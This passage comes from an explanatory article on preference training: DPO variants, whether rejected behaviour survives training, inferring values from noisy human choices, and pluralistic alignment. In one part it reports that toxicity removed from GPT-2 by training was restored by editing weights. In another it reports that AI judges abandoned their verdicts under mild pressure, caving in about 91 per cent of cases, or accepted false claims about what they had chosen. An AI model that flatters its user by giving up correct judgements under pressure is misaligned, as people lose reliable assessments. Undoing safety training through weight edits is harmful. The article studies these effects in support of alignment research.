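With λ at 0.5, the mixture probability of D can't fall below half of its reference probability. Reducing π(D) to zero therefore improves the ratio in the loss by a factor of 2 at most, and any further improvement has to come from raising π(A). If the loss on a single pair never rises during training, π(A) can't fall below half of π_ref(A) either. This is because the ratio π(A) / π_mix(D) never falls below its starting value, π_ref(A) / π_ref(D), and π_mix(D) is at least half of π_ref(D).

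The push on D also fades. It starts at half its strength under DPO, and the mixture reduces it to 9 per cent once D has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability. Bounded-DPO protects the chosen response but only slows the loss of the alternative, because the theoretical optimum for a single pair still gives A a probability of 1 and D a probability of 0.

Cho, Oh and colleagues compared it with DPO, the fine-tuning term, and DPOP, which adds a penalty to DPO whenever the chosen response's probability falls below its reference probability. IFEval tests instruction-following, and all scores are percentages.

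| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The gains over DPO are 1.5 to 2.5 points, from one training run per setting. In a separate test with 100 passes over a tiny dataset, DPO lowered the probability of both responses, while the other three losses raised the probability of the chosen one. The version with the fine-tuning term moved far from the reference model, but Bounded-DPO stayed close to it.

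SLIME, which Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, introduce, is more protective of the rejected response. They argue that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so suppressing every token in them can damage grammar and reasoning that the model needs elsewhere. Their loss has a fine-tuning term for the chosen response, a term that separates the two responses up to a fixed margin, and a penalty on any token of the rejected response that becomes too unlikely:

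```
penalty = ( log(1 + e^(-log π(token) - 1.25)) )^2.5
```

This penalty is small for likely tokens and grows quickly once a token's probability drops below about 29 per cent. It would help keep D's sentences from becoming very unlikely. It would also help keep up the probability of B's "21", the one token that training ought to make unlikely, because the penalty applies regardless of which tokens caused the rejection.

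Afanasyev and Iov trained three base models on UltraFeedback. The table includes SimPO, a loss that uses average log-probabilities per token and no reference model. Each cell shows the MT-Bench score followed by the Arena-Hard score.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.56 / 7.5 | 4.92 / 11.1 | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.49 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 / 32.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.93 / 39.8 |
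| Gemma3-4B | 4.71 / 7.6 | 5.15 / 11.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

SLIME beat DPO on MT-Bench with all three models. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored higher on Llama and SLIME on the other two, but the margins of error overlapped in every case. When Afanasyev and Iov removed the penalty that protects rejected tokens, Gemma's MT-Bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.74. Removing the fine-tuning term lowered it to 5.21, so supporting the chosen response mattered more than protecting the rejected one.

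Other remedies change the optimisation instead of the preference term. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) favours solutions where small changes to the model's scores make little difference to the loss. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) restricts how training can alter the hidden vectors, and reports that both responses keep more of their probability than under DPO, while the model ranks pairs about as accurately.

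### Whether the rejected behaviour is still there

A response can become very unlikely without the model losing the ability to produce it. If preference training only makes a behaviour less likely, the parts of the network that produce it should survive, and a small adjustment should bring it back. Neither should be true if training removes the behaviour.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined this with toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They first located 128 vectors in its weights that promote toxic words when the text activates them. Then they trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The chosen continuation was the model's ordinary output, and the rejected one was deliberately toxic. On 1,199 prompts designed to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453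 to 0.208.

The toxic vectors had hardly changed. Training had made tiny adjustments across many layers, which together shifted the hidden vectors away from the region that activates the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues easily undid this by picking seven toxic vectors and scaling the weights that control their activation by a factor of ten. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text stayed the same.

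Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and found the explanation incomplete. Giving only the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model their post-DPO activation levels reproduced 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network, some of which made toxic words less likely while others promoted their opposites. Copying all the shifts that lowered toxicity reduced it more than DPO did in two models and nearly as much in the other two.

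Yang and colleagues disagree with the earlier study about how DPO avoids toxic text, but they also found that the weights barely changed. Both studies therefore suggest that the behaviour becomes less likely without disappearing. The evidence is weaker for other behaviours, because the models in these studies had learned abusive language from huge amounts of text. A brief round of DPO with a penalty for diverging from the reference model is unlikely to erase it, though longer training with a smaller beta could erase more.

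Two broader studies also suggest that preference training mostly redirects features a model already has. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that turns a model's existing internal features up or down. It optimised the preference objective, relying more on features for style and formatting than on those for concepts such as honesty. Sinha and colleagues compared features before and after training and associate DPO with changes in the direction of features that both versions of a model share. ORPO, a loss that adds a penalty on the rejected response to ordinary fine-tuning, weakened the features instead. It also cut one Llama model's MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12, so not every preference loss leaves a model's abilities intact.

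If abusive behaviour survives training, someone with access to the weights may be able to restore it. Survival is an advantage for a useful alternative like summary D, because the model may still be able to lead with costs for a reader who wants that. But ordinary users cannot edit the weights, as Lee and colleagues did to restore toxicity, so they can get the alternative only if a prompt can still bring it out.

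## What a rejection reveals about one person's values

Making summary D less likely helps a reader only if that reader really wants it less than summary A. So when a developer adapts a model to one person, each response that person rejects has to be evidence of what they value.

### The standard inference

Economists infer values from choices in much the same way as the builders of reward models do. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate a person's attitude to risk from choices between gambles. They assume that the person has a true utility function, and that limited attention, mood or a misread question adds a random error to each judgement. Applied to preference pairs, the inference has three premises:

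1. The person has a stable reward for every response.
2. The person picks the response with the higher reward, apart from occasional errors.
3. The chance of an error depends only on the gap between the two rewards.

Together, these premises give the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rejection is evidence that the rejected response has the lower reward. Suppose a learner knows that a reader's rewards for A and D differ by 1, but has no idea which is higher. The reader then picks A, a choice with a probability of 73 per cent if A has the higher reward and 27 per cent if D does. The learner now puts the chance that D is worse at 73 per cent, and its estimate of D's reward, relative to A's, falls from 0 to −0.46. If the reader rejects D again, the chance that D is worse rises to 88 per cent.

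The arithmetic is sound, but people violate all three premises. The first, that every response has a reward, also implicitly requires that for any two responses, either one is better or they are exactly equal.

### Values and mistakes

A person who satisfies the second and third premises is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, and errs often when the options are close in value but seldom when they are far apart. Real mistakes can be more systematic. Suppose a reader who manages the clinic's budget would be better served by D, but skims the summaries and tends to pick the one with the more alarming opening. If this reader picks A nine times out of ten, the Bradley-Terry model puts A's reward 2.2 above D's, and more choices make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

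Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that choices alone can never rule out this kind of error. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

```
p(R) = π
```

For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof is short, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. The result holds even if the observer can already predict everything the person will do, so collecting more choices does not help identify the person's reward function. The table shows three explanations for why a reader always picks A over D.

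| What the reader values | How the reader chooses | Which summary would serve the reader |
|---|---|---|
| A more than D | Picks the option with the higher reward | A |
| D more than A | Picks the option with the lower reward | D |
| Neither | Picks A out of habit | Either |

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The habit explanation may even be simpler than the truth, because a realistic account of a person's biases is long. (These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any explanation the shortest program.)

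The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which cannot come from observing behaviour. For example, an observer might assume that choices made after reading the whole report reflect the reader's values better than choices made while skimming. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) holds that someone who knew both a person's behaviour and their irrationality could deduce that person's preferences. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it is a fairly weak guide when mistakes follow a pattern.

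Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to ordinary doubts as well as to the far-fetched idea that a reader always picks the worse summary on purpose. When a reader picks A over D, D may be worse for that reader, or the reader may value information about costs and have picked A by mistake. Choices can't show which explanation is right.

It is easier to tell whether a choice was a mistake when one response is a degraded copy of the other. If a hurried reader picks B, with its wrong waiting time, over A, almost everyone would call that a slip, because people assume that readers want true figures. They share no such assumption about whether a reader should want waiting times or costs first.

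### Preferences made up on the spot

The first premise requires that the person already have a reward for each response before being asked to choose. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of psychology to argue that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations are prominent at the time. The same treatment can seem more attractive when described as having a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate". A reader of the clinic summaries might pick A after a long wait for an appointment and D after a budget meeting.

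The researchers looked for unstable judgements in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. When the same annotator rated two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases. In 44 of these cases, the prompt and response were identical. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 to annotators having no real preference, and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

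The analysis included these 44 cases because their scores disagreed, so they help explain instability but do not show how common it is. Numerical ratings may also be less stable than comparisons. Someone whose idea of "50" changes from day to day could still prefer A to D every time.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks one response in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. They object to treating this preference like an answer from someone who has no preference, or whose answer depends on the wording or order of the question.

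### Choice blindness

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, indirectly tested whether asking people to explain their choices shows if they had a preference and what it was. Wu looked for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another option. Psychologists first demonstrated choice blindness with photographs of faces.

Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. After picking the better response in a pair, participants sometimes saw their choice again and had to justify it. In four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice. The response they had picked and the original labels were no longer visible.

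Participants detected only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant had picked an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the rejected response instead, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

This does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, or been reluctant to object. Some of their justifications fitted the response they had chosen, which suggests that they remembered something about it. The swaps also happened after participants had chosen, a step that ordinary labelling does not include. The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on explanations. If people can readily justify a response they rejected, their stated reasons may not reveal why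 they chose the other one.

Wu also tested 15 AI judges. After each model had chosen between two responses, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one and asked it to justify that preference. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0 per cent. In these trials, the models could still see the reasoning they had given for their original choice. When they had given only a label, four of the 15 became significantly easier to mislead. The rate for one of them, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

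Open disagreement was far more effective. In another condition, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models with valid data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 per cent. An AI judge's label can therefore be a poor guide to the same model's answer after a little pressure.

### Indifference and parity

Even a careful person with stable values may have no preference between two responses. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose one or more options from menus of gift cards, each option worth £20. Those who selected everything on a menu could receive any of the options at random, so selecting everything made sense only if they did not mind which one they got. One hundred participants made choices close to those of a consistent decision-maker, and 83 per cent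 of them were indifferent between at least two of the six options. If Gerasimou had required a single choice, these ties would have looked like preferences.

An undecided person may also care a great deal about the difference. Suppose a member of the clinic's board thinks patients and the budget matter about equally, and judges neither A nor D to be better. An editor then makes A's second bullet slightly clearer, which produces A+. The small-improvement argument, which several philosophers have used, runs as follows:

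```
1. A is neither better nor worse than D.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than D.

If A and D were equally good, A+ would be better than D.
So A is not better than D, worse than D, or equally good.
```

No set of rewards can represent this. Suppose the board member makes each comparison many times, picks A+ over A 90 per cent of the time, and picks D half the time against either one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the even split between A and D means their rewards are equal, so A+ should also beat D 90 per cent of the time, not 50.

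If each comparison appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting rewards put D halfway between A and A+, with a gap of 0.58 on either side. At a beta of 0.1, the resulting policy makes D more than 300 times as likely as A, assuming they were equally likely under the reference model. The board member never favoured D over A, but the policy does because the model has to put all three summaries on one scale.

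Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that items like A and D can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her examples include careers in law and philosophy, where adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary doesn't necessarily settle the choice. She claims that such items are still comparable, and her reasoning can be applied to the summaries. An editor could make A slightly worse in one respect at a time until it was clearly worse than D. The board member could compare that last version with D. If one small change can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, A and D must be comparable too.

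The most direct objection from other philosophers is that in these cases one option is better, or the two are equal, and we don't know which. Chang replies that ignorance is an implausible explanation when someone compares how coffee and tea taste to them, since they already have all the relevant information. She adds that a hiring committee could study two candidates' work exhaustively and still have positive grounds for judging that neither was better.

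Another objection is that "better than" is vague, like "bald", and these are borderline cases. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument in its title fails to rule this out. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, makes a similar objection to Chang's step-by-step reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Derek Parfit's view that some items are only imprecisely equal, even when all the facts are known.

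Preference learning can proceed without settling this debate, because a forced choice of A is poor evidence against D on all of these accounts. But the explanation affects what trainers should do next. More information about the report could give the board member a real preference if they are merely ignorant, but if A and D are on a par, they could study the report for a week and still be undecided.

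### A model of an undecided judge

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, turn this kind of indecision into a mathematical model. A person has several priorities with different weights, and each priority may supply evidence for one option or the other. The model keeps the two sides separate:

```
total      = evidence for A + evidence for D
difference = evidence for A - evidence for D

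indifferent   if total < t1
conflicted    if total >= t1  and  |difference| < t2 * total
decided       otherwise
```

The table applies these rules to three comparisons, with invented amounts of evidence and both thresholds set to 0.25.

| Comparison | Evidence for A | Evidence for the other | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflicted |
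| A and a copy with "rose" changed to "increased" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Indifferent |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Decided |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, so it treats the first two comparisons as almost the same. Flanigan and Si prove that this model is the special case in which both thresholds are zero and one decision can be judged on each priority without considering any other decisions.

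They then simulated what happens when a learner assumes the Bradley-Terry model but the person is sometimes undecided and has to answer anyway. The learner had to choose which of five candidates, each described by five features, should receive some benefit. The simulated person resolved indecision in one of three ways. Losses in the table are percentages of the value at stake, averaged over 40 sets of priorities.

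| How the person answers when undecided | Loss on a typical decision (%) | Loss on the worst decision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 21 |
| Follows the most important priority that favours one side | 1.1 | 17 |
| Picks the candidate more like themselves | 2.6 | 39 |

Forcing an answer did little harm on typical decisions, but the learner often misjudged the person's priorities, which did serious harm on the worst decisions. The direction of the error depended on how the person answered. If they followed one priority, the learner overrated it, and if they picked candidates similar to themselves, the learner favoured people who shared their features. A language model could learn a similar bias from a judge who breaks ties by picking the summary that sounds most like their own writing.

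### What "cannot decide" recovers

Letting the person answer "cannot decide" gives the learner information that a forced choice would hide. A choice of A over D suggests the person cares more about waiting times than costs, but does not show how much more. "Cannot decide" means the evidence on the two sides is nearly balanced, which narrows the range of possible weights considerably.

In another of Flanigan and Si's simulations, with both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the estimated weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. With forced choices, the error was 0.16, even though the simulated person resolved all indecision exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Discarding the questions that the person could not decide gave the largest error, 0.34. Letting people distinguish conflict from indifference barely sped up learning.

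These results come from simulated people who report their indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision too often to avoid effort, and that the benefit may be smaller when the learner does not select the most informative questions. But real indecision seems common in hard cases. They examined 20 interviews in which people talked through choices about who should receive a kidney, and found signs of indecision in 18, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort.

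An extra answer option does not help if a person's values concern the overall pattern of responses. Suppose the board member wants half of the clinic's reports to lead with waiting times and half with costs. The better opening for this report then depends on the other reports, which the comparison does not show. Flanigan and Si describe a person who mainly wants to share two goods evenly between two people but would slightly prefer to favour a relative. Comparisons about one good at a time reveal only the slight preference, so the learner gives both goods to the relative. Flanigan and Si prove that in such cases no method can recover the weight of the main priority from these comparisons alone.

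### When errors average out

A serious argument for forced comparisons is that they are quick, everyone answers in the same format, and random errors should cancel out over many answers. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people repeat their choices between gambles about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. If random slips cause all the inconsistency and are equally likely on every question, people pick the option they really prefer 85 to 92 per cent of the time. The majority of five independent answers would then be right more than 97 per cent of the time. Chen and Liu also prove that, with suitable questions, their estimate approaches the person's true utility function as the number of answers grows.

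Preference datasets rarely include five answers from the same person to the same question, but a model can average over similar pairs. This averaging also works reasonably well for indifferent judges who pick at random.

Averaging fails when errors lean in one direction, like those of the reader who always picks the more alarming opening. Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Averaging everyone's ratings would therefore make the prompts look safer than the more consistent annotators rated them.

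Errors can also do more damage if they are concentrated in close comparisons. Wu trained small reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping 30 per cent of the labels, and checked how often they disagreed with a model trained on the original labels. One of these models disagreed on 20 per cent of test pairs when the swaps were random, 23 per cent when the clearest pairs were swapped, and 40 per cent when the closest pairs were swapped. An undecided person who flips a coin would reverse only about half of the close pairs, so the real effect is probably smaller. But accuracy on test pairs, the usual check, could miss it, since swapping 10 per cent of labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

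Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of the questions to find unreliable answers. This would expose a judge who answers at random or whose preferences change between repetitions. The skimming reader would still pass, because they would reject D for the same bad reason nearly every time.

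## When other people would have chosen the rejected response

Repeating a question can show that a judge answers at random, but two reliable judges may still give opposite answers. One reader of the clinic's report may choose summary A every time, and another may choose D. Preference datasets usually pool many people's answers without recording who gave which, so D becomes the rejected response in every pair the first reader judged.

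If trainers keep every label, a 60 to 40 split still gives DPO a finite target, but that target makes A much more likely than D. KTO with equal weights, by contrast, always moves towards the majority. Other trainers give each pair to several judges and keep only the majority's verdict, which further reduces the minority's share of the labels. If one reader in five prefers D, it wins 20 per cent of the labels with one judge per pair, but only 10 per cent with three, because it then needs at least two votes. If one reader in ten prefers D, using three judges cuts its share from 10 per cent to 3.

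### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or instructions. For example, part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset records which response is more helpful and part records which is less harmful, but the input to a reward model trained on both parts does not indicate which question the judge was answering.

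Their motivating example is an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Users say whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

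Some invented numbers show how comparisons lead to this result. Suppose mentioning the grant costs each of the richer 80 per cent 1 point of value and gains each of the other 20 per cent 20 points. On average it is worth 3.2 points per user, yet it loses 80 per cent of its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average value, because ratings include the size of each user's gain or loss. (This assumes that people use the rating scale alike.)

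A Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many of the others it beats on each ballot. In preference learning, a response's Borda count is the average probability that a random judge prefers it to another response in the set. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, a model that can give any response any reward, and a penalty on large rewards.

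If we ignore the penalty, the model at its best fit predicts exactly the number of wins that each response actually has. A response with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so the order of the rewards must match the order of the wins.

Suppose 60 per cent of readers want waiting times first and 40 per cent care mainly about the budget. A new summary, F, has two bullets about costs and leaves out waiting times. The first group ranks the summaries A, D, F, and the second ranks them D, F, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. D beats A 40 per cent of the time and F every time, so its count is 0.7. The table also shows the results when the third summary is instead B, which has the wrong waiting time and is ranked last by everyone. The last column assumes a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that makes A and D equally likely.

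| Third summary | Borda count of A | Borda count of D | Borda count of the third | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (costs only) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | D about 21 times as likely as A |
| B (wrong waiting time) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | A about 58 times as likely as D |

Each reader's opinion of A and D is the same in every row. In the first row, D wins although most readers prefer A to both alternatives, so pooled training does not always side with the majority. What else the trainers happened to sample determines which of the two summaries the policy almost stops writing. *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a plain-language account of the work, likewise explains that the learned order sometimes matches the order of the underlying utilities and sometimes reverses it.

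The Borda rule also gives judges a reason to lie. In the first row, readers who want waiting times first could pretend to prefer F to D. D's count would fall to 0.4, F's would rise to 0.5, and A would win with 0.6. Some of the rejections of D would then be insincere. Paid annotators rarely know enough about the other responses and judges to do this, but an organised group of users clicking feedback buttons might.

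Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that some hidden context divides the judges. A model trained this way on the combined HH-RLHF data detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Marking down responses with wide ranges also made it much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The same method would mark down D, because some readers love that summary and others dislike it, which also gives it a wide range.

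### Several acceptable answers

A forced choice produces a winner even when the judge would accept both responses. Chua and colleagues therefore asked Malaysian participants to judge each response separately, so they could accept all the responses to a prompt or none. The prompts were generated from recurring topics in Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, such as language, religion and local government. Three models each wrote a response to every prompt. One was meant to agree with the position in the prompt, one to disagree and one to stay balanced, though the models did not always comply. Three participants, drawn at random from a group of 20, marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason.

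The final data covered 107 prompts and 963 ratings. For 85 prompts (79 per cent), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three raters. For 21 prompts only one response met that threshold, and for one prompt none did.

If training reduces several valid responses to a single target, a valid but less preferred response looks the same as an invalid one. Chua and colleagues call this Preference-Validity Compression. They illustrate it with the date of Malaysia's independence, for which 1957 and 1963 are both defensible. If more judges pick 1957, a preference pair records 1963 as rejected, just as it would record an incorrect date such as 1975.

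The table shows how much the picture changes when every response with majority support counts.

| Model that wrote the response | Prompts on which it was the single winner | Prompts on which most raters accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57 | 79 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 36 | 80 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview | 14 | 73 |

Gemini's responses seldom won, but raters accepted them almost as widely as the others. Tie-breaking may explain part of the contrast, because 44 of the prompts had no unique winner.

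The 79 per cent figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and does not show that different groups supported different answers. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If every rating had independently had a 65 per cent chance of being favourable, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Chua and colleagues checked whether participants who accepted more responses were less discerning, and found no link between how many responses a person accepted and how often those responses had majority support (a correlation of −0.09). But 20 people are too few to rule out a moderate link, and each person's own vote supplied half the votes a response needed for a majority.

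Three raters per prompt also give a very coarse measure of support. The researchers assigned raters at random, so a question about Sabah might have gone to three people from elsewhere. Majority support is only a proxy for validity, because two of the three raters can accept a misleading answer or reject a sound one.

The study involved no training, so it cannot show what a model would lose. In one case, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted practical advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A model that always gave the practical advice would have satisfied all three, but they would have lost the second option.

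### Five ways of handling disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on disputed ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-response combinations, and raters disagreed on 85 per cent of them. For this experiment, they used five-point ratings of toxicity, meaning rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on a group. They prepared the data in five ways and trained seven models on each version with DPO, using the better-rated response as the chosen one. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' outputs from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic).

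| Ratings used for training | Average reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating, rounded to a point on the scale | 0.229 |
| The most common rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, since keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority vote did. Averaging (second row) complicates this conclusion because it also replaces several opinions with one number, yet it achieved 95 per cent of the best result.

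Majority vote may have done badly simply because the researchers broke ties at random. If three people choose "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", no rating has a majority, so one is picked at random. The average would be "neutral", which takes all three opinions into account. If ties were frequent, that would explain why majority vote did little better than using one rater. Requiring full agreement may have done badly simply because it discarded about six-sevenths of the data.

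A toxicity score is a poor measure of pluralism. It measures how far a model has moved towards one standard, here GPT-4o-mini's, which agreed with two human experts on 85 per cent of a sample of 50 responses. A model that gave everyone the same bland, polite answer could get a perfect score. The raters did not share one standard either, as men had about 18 per cent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, but this does not establish whose idea of toxicity a shared model should follow.

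*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) suggests two measures that are more relevant. One compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of human answers. The other measures how much worse a minority fares with the shared model than with one trained for that group. For the clinic, this would mean measuring how often budget readers receive a summary they would accept.

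### Training on shares of opinion

Soft labels replace the verdict on a pair with the share of judges who chose each response. If 60 per cent prefer A to D, and p is the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to A winning, the loss is

```
loss = -0.6 * log(p) - 0.4 * log(1 - p)
```

Training on every individual label has the same optimum as training on soft labels, but soft labels can give each pair equal weight however many people judged it. Either way, the rewards reflect a 60 to 40 split instead of treating it as unanimous, but at a beta of 0.1 the policy still seldom writes D, the response the minority preferred.

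Soft labels and separate outputs for each annotator did not help much in a related task. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained classifiers to label social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, using a dataset with three annotators per post. Each classifier either learned from majority labels, learned from soft labels, or had a separate output for each annotator, with those outputs averaged at the end.

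| Training | Accuracy where annotators agreed (%) | Accuracy where they disagreed (%) | Average confidence in wrong answers on hateful-or-offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1 | 57.9 | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2 | 57.7 | 0.65 |
| Separate outputs | 82.6 | 54.5 | 0.50 |

The methods that kept disagreement made the classifier less confident when it was wrong, but no more accurate, on posts that annotators called either hateful or offensive. Accuracy is an awkward test here because the classifier has to name one label, even if it perfectly reproduces a split in which two annotators call a post offensive and one calls it hateful.

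### A set of reward functions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the functions that score one response higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. In the clinic example, functions with a total weight of 0.6 would score A above D, those with the remaining 0.4 would score D above A, and all of them would score A above B. A single reward function that ranks A first predicts that 100 per cent of people prefer A to D instead of 60, a squared error of 0.16, while the calibrated set has an error of zero.

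Each reward function then trains its own policy, so at least one policy learns to treat D as the better summary. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use the policies:

- Show the user several policies' answers, or combine them into one statement.
- Choose the policy that best matches preferences the user has declared.
- Pick a policy at random for each request, in proportion to its weight.

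With the third option, D would appear in about 40 per cent of responses, compared with less than 2 per cent under DPO at a beta of 0.1. But because the random choice doesn't depend on the reader, readers would get the summary they prefer 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), whereas giving everyone A would satisfy 60 per cent. Choosing a policy by each reader's declared preference could satisfy nearly everyone.

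The set does not need to be large. If trainers could copy the true reward functions of 25 random people, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 0.25 / 25, or 0.01, which is an error of about 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set whose size grows in proportion to 1/error is always enough. A random sample of 25 can still miss small minorities, with a 36 per cent chance of leaving out a view that 4 per cent of people hold.

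In practice nobody observes those reward functions, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general. Halpern and colleagues instead add one reward model at a time, training each on the remaining error. The resulting sets were better calibrated than the best possible single reward.

This method can run without a record of who gave which answer, but then it cannot recover the real groups. Suppose half of a population ranks three summaries A, D, C and the other half ranks them C, D, A. The population splits evenly on every pair, as it would if half ranked them D, A, C and half C, A, D. The safest compromise is D in the first population and A in the second, but both populations produce the same anonymous pairwise data. If each judge compared all three summaries, the difference would be obvious. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*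 (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for collecting such ternary preferences when trainers cannot observe how judges differ.

### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) address minority preferences more directly. They prove that a policy trained on one pooled reward must serve a group with distinctive preferences less well than a policy trained for that group could. Their lower bound on this shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

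Their method uses an algorithm called expectation-maximization to fit a separate reward model to each of several groups. It then trains one policy for whichever group is worst off:

```
maximise over policies:
    (lowest average reward of any group) - beta * (distance from reference model)
```

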